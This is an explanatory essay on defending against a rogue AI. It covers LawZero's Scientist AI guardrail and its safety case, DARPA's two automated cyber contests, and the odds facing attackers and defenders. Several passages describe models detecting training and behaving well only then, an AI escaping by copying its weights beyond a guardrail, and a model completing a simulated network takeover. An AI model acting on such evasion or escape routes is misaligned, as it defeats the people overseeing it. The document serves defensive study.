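A hospital might have the rule "do not disrupt patient care", and a defensive agent might propose disconnecting an infected file server. If the rule means only that medical devices must stay on, the chance that disconnecting the server breaks it may be 1 per cent. If it also means that nobody's treatment may be delayed, the chance may be 30 per cent. The chance of breaking the rule in at least one of these senses is at least 30 per cent, so a guardrail with a 5 per cent threshold would block the disconnection. This is a sensible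 way to treat a vague rule, but it makes the guardrail very cautious, and caution can do harm while an intruder is spreading.

Drexler suggested something similar in his 2018 talk. An AI planning an action could consult a model that predicts what people would think of the result. Such a model fits his definition of a service, since it needs broad knowledge for one bounded job. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that a Scientist AI could in principle guard any agent, no matter how developers had built that agent.

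### What the 2026 safety case covers

Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). LawZero planned to start with open-source models and expand through partnerships with governments or research institutions (Campus Technology, 2025, *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). The quick version of the guardrail adapts an existing language model. The full version would be trained from scratch, because a model that has learned by imitating people may also have picked up human drives such as self-preservation.

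LawZero's main published advance since then is mathematical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. One condition is that developers mark most ordinary text in the training data as something that somebody claimed. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company stating that its product is safe, which is evidence that the company made the statement but leaves open whether it is true. A guardrail should likewise treat an agent's message that "this is a routine backup" as a claim.

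The other main condition is "consequence invariance", which means that developers never reward the predictor for what happens in the world after it answers. Training therefore doesn't directly favour answers that steer events. To cause a disaster, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few possible predictors do this, and that training doesn't particularly favour them.

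Their guardrail also makes a more useful comparison than a fixed limit on risk. It withholds an output if

log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) > α

where the odds are the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm, and α is a threshold that people choose. Suppose that leaving the hospital's server connected carries a 60 per cent chance of harm, because the intruder is spreading, while disconnecting it carries a 30 per cent chance. The odds are 1.5 and about 0.43, and the difference in their natural logarithms is about −1.25. With any α of zero or more, the guardrail lets the defensive agent go ahead, whereas a flat limit of 5 per cent would have stopped it. The comparison works only if the predictor has a good idea of what the intruder will do if left alone.

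The safety case has large gaps as a defence against a rogue AI. It doesn't cover unintentional errors, which a hostile agent has reason to look for. If the guardrail wrongly rates one kind of file transfer as harmless, the agent can keep using it, even though the predictor has no hidden goal. The case also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or larger agents that use the predictor as a component. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for marking data but don't give a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

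Some of LawZero's experiments on existing models bear on the quick version. LawZero's *Research* describes tests on Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence and then asked which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could tell easily, often without a single error. They could also learn, from examples in the prompt, to distinguish random noise from dropout, a method of switching off parts of a network that developers have used during training. The researchers therefore raise the possibility that a model could detect when it is in training. A model that can do this might behave well only then, which would be a serious defect in a guardrail. (How well a weaker model can watch a stronger one is a research question in its own right.)

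### Actions that never reach the guardrail

A guardrail such as a Scientist AI can block only the actions that pass through it. While an agent is running on its developer's computers, the developer can send every command and outgoing message through the guardrail. A good guardrail might stop the agent from copying its weights to outside computers. But if the agent has already escaped and is running on rented servers, the developer can no longer send its actions through the guardrail.

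A rogue AI running on machines that its original developer doesn't control would still need other people's cooperation for some actions. A cloud company or an exchange could extend the guardrail to these cases by using a predictor to estimate whether a customer is a rogue AI. This wouldn't help against an AI that steals computing time through a software flaw, because nobody is asked to approve the theft.

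A prediction also doesn't stop anything by itself. If a cloud company's predictor gives a 90 per cent chance that a customer is a rogue AI, the AI keeps running until somebody closes the account. *AI Safety* treats the Scientist AI as one component that must be combined with independent verification and operational controls. According to Fortune (2026), Bengio doesn't think a technical solution is enough either, and he worries that people could misuse even a safe method for political ends.

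The company could let software close accounts automatically whenever the estimate passes a threshold. The defence as a whole would then act without human approval, although the predictor would still only make predictions. Bengio and colleagues want this kind of agency to be in ordinary code that people can inspect, which is a real improvement on leaving it inside a neural network. But if the threshold were too low, an honest predictor could still help to cut off thousands of legitimate businesses in a few minutes.

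## What did the Cyber Grand Challenge show about defence at machine speed?

In the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven computer systems attacked and defended one another's software for just over nine hours without human intervention. DARPA ran the contest to test whether machines could find and repair software flaws on their own. More than 100 teams had entered, and the programme cost about $55 million, according to *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem* (Kerner, 2016). The contest is relevant to containment because the systems were narrow, acted without needing human approval, and faced opponents that were trying to beat them.

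### A small, closed world

The programs in the contest ran on DECREE, an operating system built for it. A program makes a "system call" when it needs the operating system to do something for it, such as send data over a network. Linux has more than 300 kinds of system call, while DECREE has seven. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), an account by the team that came third, lists them: stop, send, receive, wait for data, obtain memory, release memory, and get random numbers. DECREE has no stored files, so an intruder can't leave anything behind for later.

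This simplicity mattered because a tool that analyses a program needs a model of what each system call does, and writing seven models is far easier than writing 300. Many members of the same team, writing as Team Shellphish (2017) in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the time.

DARPA supplied 82 new programs, all with deliberate flaws, and usually had 15 in use at once. Each system ran its own copy of every program in use. The game lasted 96 rounds, according to the archive in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, and each round took at least five minutes. In any round, a system could attack its rivals' copies and submit repaired versions of its own. The organisers showed every repaired version to all seven systems, so a repair that relied on secrecy was unlikely to work for long.

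### From a crash to a patch

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a program that asks for a name and sets aside 20 bytes of memory to hold it. The next four bytes hold the "return address", which is where the processor continues when this part of the program finishes.

The system first has to find an input that makes the program crash. A fuzzer tries thousands of inputs, and eventually one of them is a name longer than 20 letters. The extra letters overwrite the return address, the processor jumps to a meaningless address, and the program crashes. Fuzzers do badly when a program requires one exact value, such as a password, to continue. The systems handled these cases with symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown in a set of equations and solves for a value that passes the check.

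The winning system, Mayhem, combined the two. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, reports that fuzzing found 67 per cent of its bugs and symbolic execution 33 per cent. Often symbolic execution reached a promising part of the program and the fuzzer then found the flaw there. (David Brumley led ForAllSecure, the company that built Mayhem.)

The second step turns the crash into an exploit. The system retraces the crash with equations and determines that bytes 21 to 24 of the name become the return address. It then uses an equation solver to find a name whose first 20 bytes are the attacker's instructions and whose next four are their address. When the program reads this name, it runs the attacker's code. To score, a system had to prove control by crashing the program with agreed values in the processor, or by reading four bytes from a secret page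 of memory.

Mayhem then patched the program. It added general protections to the whole program, which make many flaws harder to exploit whether or not anyone has found them. Where it had found a bug, it also inserted a safety check. It replayed tests it had generated from the original program to see whether the patched version still worked and how much slower it was.

The last step was to decide whether to install the patch. Mayhem's builders gave this decision to a separate expert system because the scoring rule often made it better to keep running a program with a known flaw.

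### When is a patch worth installing?

The contest's designers, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, give the rule for each program in each round:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the program fails functional tests or uses over 5 per cent more time or memory. Security is 2 if no rival exploited the program in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation, which rewards attack, is 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the system exploited.

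Suppose a patch would stop every attack but cut availability to 0.8. Let p be the chance that a rival exploits the unpatched program in a given round. Evaluation multiplies both options equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The unpatched program scores 2 − p on average, while the patched version scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The patched version therefore scores higher only if p is greater than 0.4. For any availability a, the condition is p > 2(1 − a).

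Installing a patch also took the program offline for one round, in which it scored nothing. If the program has n rounds left, including the lost one, the condition becomes

p > 2(1 − a) + 2a/n

With a = 0.8 and ten rounds left, the chance of attack now has to exceed 0.56. Even with a perfect patch (a = 1), it has to exceed 0.2.

The real chance of an exploit was lower than most teams expected. Rivals proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 programs. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) rebuilt the scores round by round from DARPA's data, and the totals imply that somebody had a working exploit for a given program in about 18 per cent of rounds. The average program stayed in use for about 17 rounds. With these two figures, the formula implies that patching every program immediately was worthwhile only if the patches preserved more than about 96 per cent of availability.

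Doing nothing was a surprisingly good policy. fuzyll calculates that an idle system would have scored about 258,500 points and come third, winning $750,000. fuzyll admits this estimate may be too high, since some attacks may have failed only because every rival had already patched.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues replayed the contest with different policies for their own system, Mechanical Phish:

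| Policy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch as soon as possible (what it did) | 254,452 | Third |
| Patch only programs it had learned to exploit itself | 271,506 | First |
| Attack but never patch | 267,065 | Second |
| Do nothing | 255,678 | Third |

Mechanical Phish exploited 15 programs, and the next best system exploited 11. It lost first place because of a choice its builders made a few hours before the start, when they couldn't know how few programs the others would exploit.

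Patching is more worthwhile against stronger attackers, so the contest doesn't show that defenders in general should patch less. All 82 programs had flaws, but no system exploited 62 of them. If the attackers had been able to exploit every program in every round, p would have been 1, and with 17 rounds left a patch would have been worthwhile even if it cut a program's availability by over 40 per cent. A defender that has tuned its policy against ordinary intruders could therefore be badly wrong about a more capable one. The scoring rule also penalised break-ins lightly. An exploited program still earned half its security points and could earn full points again in the next round, whereas a company that loses its customers' records can't get them back by patching later.

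### How Mayhem won

Mayhem finished with 270,042 points, ahead of Xandra with 262,036 and Mechanical Phish with 254,452. The last system, Crspy, had 236,248.

Mayhem won although it was idle for much of the game. Brumley writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them* that it stopped submitting anything after round 40, and the organisers refused to let the team restart it. According to fuzyll's figures, Mayhem was about 11,900 points ahead of an idle system after 40 rounds, and about 11,500 ahead at the end. Its whole advantage came from those early rounds, when it was finding flaws, attacking rivals and choosing its patches well. The breakdown shows a risk of removing people from the process, since a technician could probably have restarted Mayhem in minutes, but the rules on full autonomy forbade it.

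### Mayhem against people

DEF CON, the hacker convention taking place at the same time, holds a well-known contest of this kind for human teams. The contest's organisers, LegitBS, adapted their game to DECREE so that Mayhem could enter. Mike Walker, who ran DARPA's programme, predicted that any result except last place "would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem came last of 15, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555 (LegitBS, 2016). But it finished only 1,321 points behind the next team, and Brumley says it was beating some of the human teams on two of the three days.

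Vamosi, in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, interviewed people from both contests about why Mayhem lost the human one. One reason was the choice of programs. DARPA's final had many programs of easy to moderate difficulty, while the human contest had about a dozen, all very hard. Mayhem's great strength was working on many programs at once, which helped less when there were so few.

Each team received records of the network traffic reaching its programs, which are a good way to learn about rivals' exploits. At DEF CON, the organisers accidentally swapped the sender and the recipient in these records. The human players saw that the records made no sense and corrected them. Mayhem couldn't detect the error, and one of its builders spent much of a night fixing the problem, after which Mayhem found a few more crashes. Its last place is therefore weak evidence about its skill at finding flaws,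 because it had faulty data for part of the contest. It is much better evidence that specialised systems fail when something happens that their designers didn't foresee.

People also missed things that Mayhem found. The winning team knew of a flaw that let an attacker write a single zero byte in the wrong place, but considered it too awkward to exploit. Mayhem built a working exploit in several stages and used it against them. The team also sometimes copied Mayhem's patches, knowing that Mayhem didn't hide back doors in them to trap anyone who copied them, as human rivals were known to do.

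Shellphish also entered the human contest and let Mechanical Phish play alongside its members. The system used inputs that people had tried on a program as starting points for its own search. It found more than half of the combined team's vulnerabilities in this way, though the team came only tenth. People can help a narrow system by pointing it towards places it wouldn't have reached alone, without having to approve each action.

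### Would it work against a general agent?

The contest showed that narrow systems can go from an unfamiliar program to an installed patch in minutes, without human help. They produced 421 replacement programs in one day. According to Communications of the ACM, one system even proved a version of a flaw in the Sendmail email program that researchers had long used as an example of what automatic tools couldn't find. Defence at machine speed therefore doesn't have to wait for a general AI, at least where the task is to repair a known set of programs under fixed rules.

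The Cyber Grand Challenge showed very little about whether narrow systems could hold off a general agent, because every attacker in the final was as narrow as the defenders. An attacker could only send data to a program through the organisers' system. It couldn't steal an administrator's password, trick a member of staff, or break into the computer that delivered the patches. Since programs stored nothing, it also couldn't hide on a machine and spread from there. Of the aims of containment, the contest tested only keeping an intruder out.

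Some systems used tricks that the contest's designers hadn't intended, but people had thought of those tricks beforehand. One team's exploits started an endless loop after scoring, which used up the victim's processor time and could slow its other programs. Another team added a fake flaw to most of its patched programs. Rivals could trigger the flaw on their own analysis machines but never on the contest hardware, so several wasted attacks on it. A general agent might invent tricks like the endless loop during an attack, and it might also notice that a flaw was suspiciously easy to find.

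The systems' methods for repairing flaws were harder to extend beyond DECREE than their methods for finding them. Brumley's group had already run Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, and found 13,875 new bugs, at a cost of about $21 per working exploit. But Shoshitaishvili and colleagues doubted that their patching method would work well on large, real programs. In 2019 Brumley said ForAllSecure's commercial service mostly pointed out problems for human experts to fix.

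Language models have since given cyber reasoning systems a way to read and rewrite source code, which the 2016 systems lacked. DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, had these systems repair widely used open-source software, and DARPA has made all seven finalists' systems publicly available. Attackers can also use language models, so a defender can no longer assume that an opponent is limited to one kind of task.

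## How well can AI systems find and repair software flaws on their own?

DARPA ran its second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, with ARPA-H, the US agency for advanced health research. Forty-two teams entered, and seven advanced from the semi-final in August 2024. Each finalist then had $2 million and a year to improve its system, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a security company whose system came second.

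### What the systems had to do

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final. Many of the researchers belonged to the winning team, but they worked from the organisers' records and showed drafts to all seven teams. The final lasted about 143 hours, and the rules forbade any human help throughout.

The organisers planted flaws in copies of projects such as curl, which transfers data, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. They based most of these flaws on old ones but wrote them afresh, so that a language model couldn't have seen the answers in its training data. In 16 of the 48 scored tasks, a system had to search a whole project. In the other 32, it had to look for flaws in a change to the code, such as an update submitted by a programmer. The code came to 54 million lines, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection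 point for cyber defense* (2025). Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

A system earned up to 2 points for proving a flaw existed by supplying an input that made the program crash or misbehave, and up to 6 for repairing it. It could earn another point for judging whether a bug report from another tool was right. Matching the proof, patch and report for the same flaw earned up to 7 points, and a wrong match could lose as many. Late submissions earned as little as half the points.

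The rules also cut a team's points if many of its submissions were wrong. If r is the share that were right, the figures that Zhang and colleagues give fit the formula

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

A system that is wrong half the time (r = 0.5) loses about 6 per cent of its points. The loss is negligible at r = 0.9 and about 13 per cent at r = 0.4. False reports would matter more to the volunteers who maintain open-source projects, because one of them has to read every report.

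The final tested how much software a defender can repair before an attacker arrives. In 2016 each system had six rivals trying to exploit its programs, but in this final no attacker was trying to find the flaws first, and teams could not try to break each other's patches.

### From source code to a patch

Most finalists combined fuzzing with language models. The fuzzers used the harnesses that often come with open-source projects. A harness is a small program that feeds test input to one part of the software.

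Suppose a program has a flaw in how it handles the contents of a compressed document. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random mostly produces files that won't decompress, so it rarely reaches the flaw. A language model can read the source code, work out the format, and write a short script that builds a suitable document and compresses it correctly. One of the planted flaws was behind this kind of compression. Six of the seven systems used language models to write starting inputs for their fuzzers, and several also used them when a fuzzer got stuck.

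Five systems used language models to look for suspicious places in the code, usually alongside static analysis, which examines a program without running it. In most of them, a model then wrote an input meant to trigger the suspected flaw, observed the result, and tried again. A fuzzer could sometimes make a failed input cause a crash by changing a few bytes.

After a crash, the system gave a language model the crash report and let it search the code for the cause. The model proposed a patch, and ordinary software rebuilt the program and ran the crashing input again. Six systems also ran the project's own tests. If anything failed, the model received the error and tried again.

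These checks matter because language models sometimes report flaws that don't exist. A crash proves that something is wrong, regardless of what the model reported. Three systems also wrote some patches without a proof, for flaws that are easy to see but hard to trigger. They limited how many of these they submitted and usually submitted them late, since a wrong guess lost them points.

### Many methods or mostly language models?

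Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won with its system Atlantis. The team added any method that found something the others missed, including custom fuzzers, symbolic execution and several kinds of language-model agent. It did the same for repair. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* describes ten instances of eight patching agents, which ran one after another until one produced a working patch.

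Language models powered most of the methods used by Theori, an American and South Korean security company, according to its team leader, Tyler Nighswander (Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*). Theori (2025) says its system, RoboDuck, was the only finalist with a complete method of proving flaws that needed no fuzzing. RoboDuck collected possible bugs and used the model's confidence to discard weak ones. It then used one agent to reach the suspicious code and another to trigger the flaw. The agents had limited freedom because they followed set workflows based on how human experts take programs apart (Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, 2025).

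| | Team Atlanta | Theori |
|---|---|---|
| Points for proving flaws in C | 52.6 | 22.7 |
| Points for proving flaws in Java | 27.0 | 31.6 |
| Points for patches | 171.0 | 101.6 |
| Submissions that were correct | 91% | 44% |
| Final score | 392.8 | 210.7 |

Theori did better than any other team at proving flaws in Java, where fuzzing is weakest. In laboratory tests by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary fuzzers found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java programs tend to expect more structured input, which a fuzzer's random changes break.

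Theori lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Without the penalty, it would have placed second and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million. But we can't tell from the table which design is better, because Theori's system largely stopped scoring after the fourth of the contest's seven phases.

### What the seven systems found and repaired

Together, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 6 in C and 12 in Java. They wrote patches for 11 of these, all in Java.

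DARPA has published two sets of percentages for the flaws planted in its AI Cyber Challenge. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Andrew Carney, who ran the contest, reported that 77 per cent were found and 61 per cent repaired, or 54 and 43 out of 70. DARPA's current figures are 86 and 68 per cent. The counts of 54 and 43 are unchanged, but the total is now 63 because the contest's administrator reviewed and reduced it, according to an editor's note. The note gives no reason for removing the seven flaws. Zhang and colleagues also count 63 in the scored tasks, and mention five further tasks that the organisers excluded because they had no harness. The seven flaws may have been in those tasks.

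DARPA's article also mistakenly describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws that the systems *identified*. The systems repaired 43 of the 54 flaws they found, or about 80 per cent.

In the semi-final, the systems had found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and repaired 25 per cent, taking two hours per patch. Part of the improvement came from changing a semi-final rule that required a team to have its own proof of a flaw before a patch could count. That rule had held back systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them.

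The seven teams spent about $359,000 altogether and repaired 43 planted flaws, which comes to about $8,300 per repaired flaw. That figure is too high for a single system, since all seven teams were paying to work on the same flaws, but it gives a better idea of the cost of a repair than the average of about $152 per successful task. A proof, a patch, a verdict on a bug report and a correct match each counted as a success, and several could concern the same flaw.

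All these totals combine seven systems, so a defender running one should expect lower totals. Nobody knows how many real flaws the 54 million lines contain, so the 18 found could be most of them or very few. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches. They don't explain why their figures differ from DARPA's, but DARPA published its figures while flaws were still being disclosed to the projects' maintainers.

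### Reliability decided much of the ranking

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the scores to systems breaking down. Wireshark was the most likely cause of the breakdowns in both Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems. Its 47 harnesses took up about 21 gigabytes each, roughly a terabyte in total, which could fill a system's disks and crash it. In Lacrosse, another finalist's system, the computer that assigned work failed when it ran out of memory. Atlantis failed on every task from one Java project without reporting an error.

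Team Atlanta's leader, Taesoo Kim, recalls in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) that the team found a serious fault six hours before the deadline and was making repairs at 5 a.m. The team writes that when it won, "relief overshadowed excitement".

Some of the AI systems' mistakes were small. One planted flaw in systemd, a core part of many Linux systems, crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but AI systems that ran it only once discarded valid proofs of the flaw.

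Zhang and colleagues tried simple methods under ideal conditions to find out how hard the contest was. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Two basic patching agents, which received a proof for each flaw, correctly repaired 31 and 33. A system that used only these methods, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three.

Language models still added to what fuzzing could find. Six of the finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the laboratory fuzzers had missed, for a total of 22 distinct flaws. Of these, 15 were in tasks about a change to the code, where the change narrowed the search. This suggests that defenders will gain more from checking each update as it arrives than from searching a large old program for flaws.

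The breakdowns are a bad sign for defence against an intelligent opponent. Wireshark disabled systems just by being large, but an attacker who has studied a defender's system could deliberately prepare files that fill its disks or exhaust its memory. All seven designs are public, so such a weakness may not be hard to find.

### When is a patch correct?

The contest's organisers checked each patch against the proofs from all seven teams and tested the program's normal functions. This is stricter than replaying one crash, but a wrong patch can still pass if nobody thought to test for its particular fault.

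Zhang and colleagues measured how often this matters. They used two patching agents: MultiRetrieval, a simple one from Atlantis, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Two experts then read the patches that had passed all the automatic checks:

| Agent | Passed automatic checks | Wrong on expert review | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |

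Some patches hid the symptom but left the cause in place. For example, agents often dealt with an infinite loop by limiting the number of repetitions. Other patches blocked the path used in the proof of the flaw but left another path to it open. Still others removed the flaw but damaged the program, for example by making an image library produce the wrong colours along the edges of a picture.

Incomplete repairs are the most dangerous for containment, because the defender believes the flaw is gone while an attacker who reads the patch learns where to look for what remains. A patch that damages the program gives an attacker less direct help, but after a few of these, administrators may stop trusting automatic repairs.

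The finalists' patches varied widely in accuracy. Organisers accepted 84 per cent of Team Atlanta's patches, 79 per cent of Trail of Bits' and all of Shellphish's. Shellphish fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes before submitting the patch, but Zhang and colleagues think its strict filtering and the particular flaws it repaired also contributed to its perfect record. Only 32 per cent of Theori's patches and 23 per cent of another finalist's were accepted, mostly because of bursts of bad patches on one or two tasks. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several proofs of the flaw, fuzz the repaired program, or have a language model criticise the patch.

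Even at 84 per cent, about 160 of every 1,000 patches are wrong, and people have to check them to find out which. The finalists' rates may also be too high compared with those in the table, because the organisers relied on tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests need better ways to judge whether a patch does what the program's developers would want.

Eleven of the 63 planted flaws were not repaired by any finalist or by either of the two agents in the laboratory. Seven of these were in Java, including four infinite loops. A memory error usually produces a report pointing to the line where the program crashed, but an infinite loop gives little clue to its cause. Systems also failed to find some flaws that required a long chain of exact steps, such as encrypting data and then encoding it, because a language model's small errors accumulated.

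Some of these limits may already be out of date. The laboratory tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and Zhang and colleagues describe the results of newer models in early 2026 as "striking". They still expect language models to need conventional tools alongside them, because the models make things up and can give different answers to the same question.

### From the contest to real projects

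DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By the time the programme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA paid out $830,000 of the money.

Repairs are harder to count than discoveries. In the contest, a flaw counted as repaired once a system produced an acceptable patch. In a real project, a maintainer must also accept the patch and users must install it, which can take much longer than 45 minutes.

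| Where | Flaws found | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, semi-final 2024 | 22 of 59 | 15 patches |
| Planted, final 2025 | 54 of 63 | 43 patches |
| Real, final 2025 (DARPA) | 18 | 11 patches |
| Real, final 2025 (Zhang and colleagues) | 25 | 12 patches |
| Real, follow-on work to March 2026 | 83 | No total reported |

The systems first needed substantial adaptation. They had to produce reports for people instead of data for a scoring program, and Trail of Bits built a new system to examine medical devices because device software usually comes without source code. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven published systems were largely unusable outside their original teams because each depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. Trail of Bits had also released a version of its system for laptops. Chin and colleagues built a common framework and moved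 Atlantis into it, where it found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in 8 projects. Georgia Tech (2026) reports that the new version can run on ordinary machines and work alongside other teams' systems.

Owners of critical infrastructure have been slow to accept help. Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that Theori had agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some didn't understand how the systems would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others wanted the help but couldn't get permission. Making the systems better at finding flaws would not solve any of these problems.

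Google developed Big Sleep to find flaws and CodeMender to repair them, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives defenders access to a frontier model. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 and said it was too dangerous to release publicly, the DARPA finalists were less impressed than most people. Nighswander said they had been living in that world for a while. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits warned that a company could spend $50,000 to $75,000 running a large model over its code and learn little of use. Both men work for companies with rival systems, so their comparisons need independent testing. Whichever model is better, cost will matter to a hospital or a volunteer project.

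### How narrow are these systems?

A finalist's system is narrow and bounded, even though it works for days without human help. It can't decide to investigate an employee or move to another company's network.

The finalists' systems were built from much more general parts than the 2016 systems. Every finalist used commercial language models for repair, and almost all the spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. One team, All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, used a language model to write over 90 per cent of its system's code.

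The contest is therefore good evidence that a general model with one job and firm limits can do useful defensive work. It is much weaker evidence that a defence could work with no general model at all. Fuzzing alone could find about half of the planted flaws, but no finalist offered a way to repair them without a language model.

Specialised software around the model still helped in 2025. Claude Code, which was not designed specifically for the task, did slightly better than MultiRetrieval, but the finalists' complete systems repaired 16 flaws that neither agent could. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems with more autonomy. If engineers remove the fixed workflows, keeping the model safe will depend more on limiting what it can access.

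A narrow task also doesn't make a system purely defensive. To prove that a flaw exists, the system has to produce an input that triggers it, which is the first step towards an exploit, as it was for Mayhem. Zhang and colleagues warn that others could adapt the published designs to generate exploits automatically. An attacker who does so can skip the patching, which is hard to get right.

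## Does the attacker or the defender gain more from AI?

People in computer security often say that a defender must succeed every time and an attacker only once, though this fits some attacks much better than others. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, lists this asymmetry among the attacker's historical advantages. AI could increase the advantage, because software can attempt break-ins far more cheaply than skilled people can.

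Suppose an attacker tries to break into 1,000 organisations, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing to keep it out. The chance that all of them keep it out is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of getting into at least one, even though each has an excellent defence.

Now suppose the attacker wants something in one particular network and needs 32 steps to reach it. If the defenders have a 10 per cent chance of noticing each step, the chance that they miss all 32 is 0.9³², or about 3 per cent. The defenders have the advantage here because they only have to notice one step.

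The 1,000 targets are a good model of a rogue AI that will accept any foothold, such as somewhere to leave a spare copy of itself. The 32 steps are a better model of one that needs control of a specific power company. But an AI that can run many attacks at once may not need a specific target. If it has a 3.4 per cent chance of crossing any one network unnoticed, it has an even chance of crossing at least one after trying 20, and a 97 per cent chance after trying 100. According to *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the center's Andrew Lohn argues that adaptive, large-scale attackers undermine "defence in depth", the practice of protecting a system with several layers of security.

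An AI that tries 100 networks would alert the defenders of about 97 of them. Later attempts become harder if the first few defenders quickly tell the others what they saw, but companies often keep break-ins to themselves, and then the AI can repeat the same attack.

### When the odds depend on one another

Both calculations multiply probabilities together, which is correct only if the events are independent.

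The 1,000 organisations might all use the same remote-access program, and the 0.1 per cent might be the chance that the attacker finds a flaw in it. The attacker then has only a 0.1 per cent chance of getting in anywhere, but if it can get into one organisation, it can get into all 1,000. The average number of break-ins is still one. Shared software therefore makes successful attacks rarer, but each one reaches far more organisations. This is bad for containment because a rogue AI could take over many machines before anyone had written a patch.

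Detection can be just as uneven. Suppose nobody is watching half of all networks, while defenders of the other half have a 20 per cent chance of noticing each step. The average is still 10 per cent, but the chance that an intruder completes 32 steps unnoticed is now

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8³² ≈ 50 per cent

instead of 3 per cent. Detection rates averaged over many organisations can therefore be very misleading.

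Defenders also have to notice the intruder early enough to stop it. Kutscher reports in *M-Trends 2026* that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025. In espionage cases the median was 122 days. These figures probably make defenders look worse than they are, because a company that catches an intruder quickly has little reason to call Mandiant.

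### What AI attackers can do so far

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, has a 32-step test that runs from exploring a simulated company network to taking it over completely. In April 2026 the Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

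The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. If a defender had a 10 per cent chance of noticing each step and stopped the attack as soon as they noticed one, the model's success rate would fall from 30 per cent to about 1 per cent (0.3 × 0.034), assuming it behaved in the same way. A model that detected monitoring might act more stealthily, so the rate could be higher. The test is good evidence that a model can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network without human help, but it provides little evidence about networks whose defenders respond. More capable models have appeared since the test.

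Evidence from real attacks is older and mostly concerns criminals who use AI as an assistant. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and attributes most successful intrusions to human and organisational failures. According to CISO Platform's *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary of the telecommunications company Verizon's annual report on data breaches, less than 2.5 per cent of the AI-assisted malware that Verizon examined used techniques that were rare or had no known examples. This favours defenders who prepare for familiar methods, but criminals have no reason to invent techniques while the old ones still work, whereas a rogue AI facing a stronger defence might have reason to.

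### Most of the delay comes after the patch

The patch gap is the time from when attackers can use a flaw until a given machine has the patch. It includes both writing the patch and installing it. Finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, so AI may greatly reduce the writing time, but installation is much slower.

Verizon's 2024 report estimated that organisations took 55 days after a patch was released to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Attackers typically began mass exploitation after 5 days. If organisations install patches at a steady rate, the share of machines still exposed t days after release is 0.5^(t/55), which is 94 per cent on day 5. Using AI to write the patch faster would not change this share, because the count starts when the patch is released.

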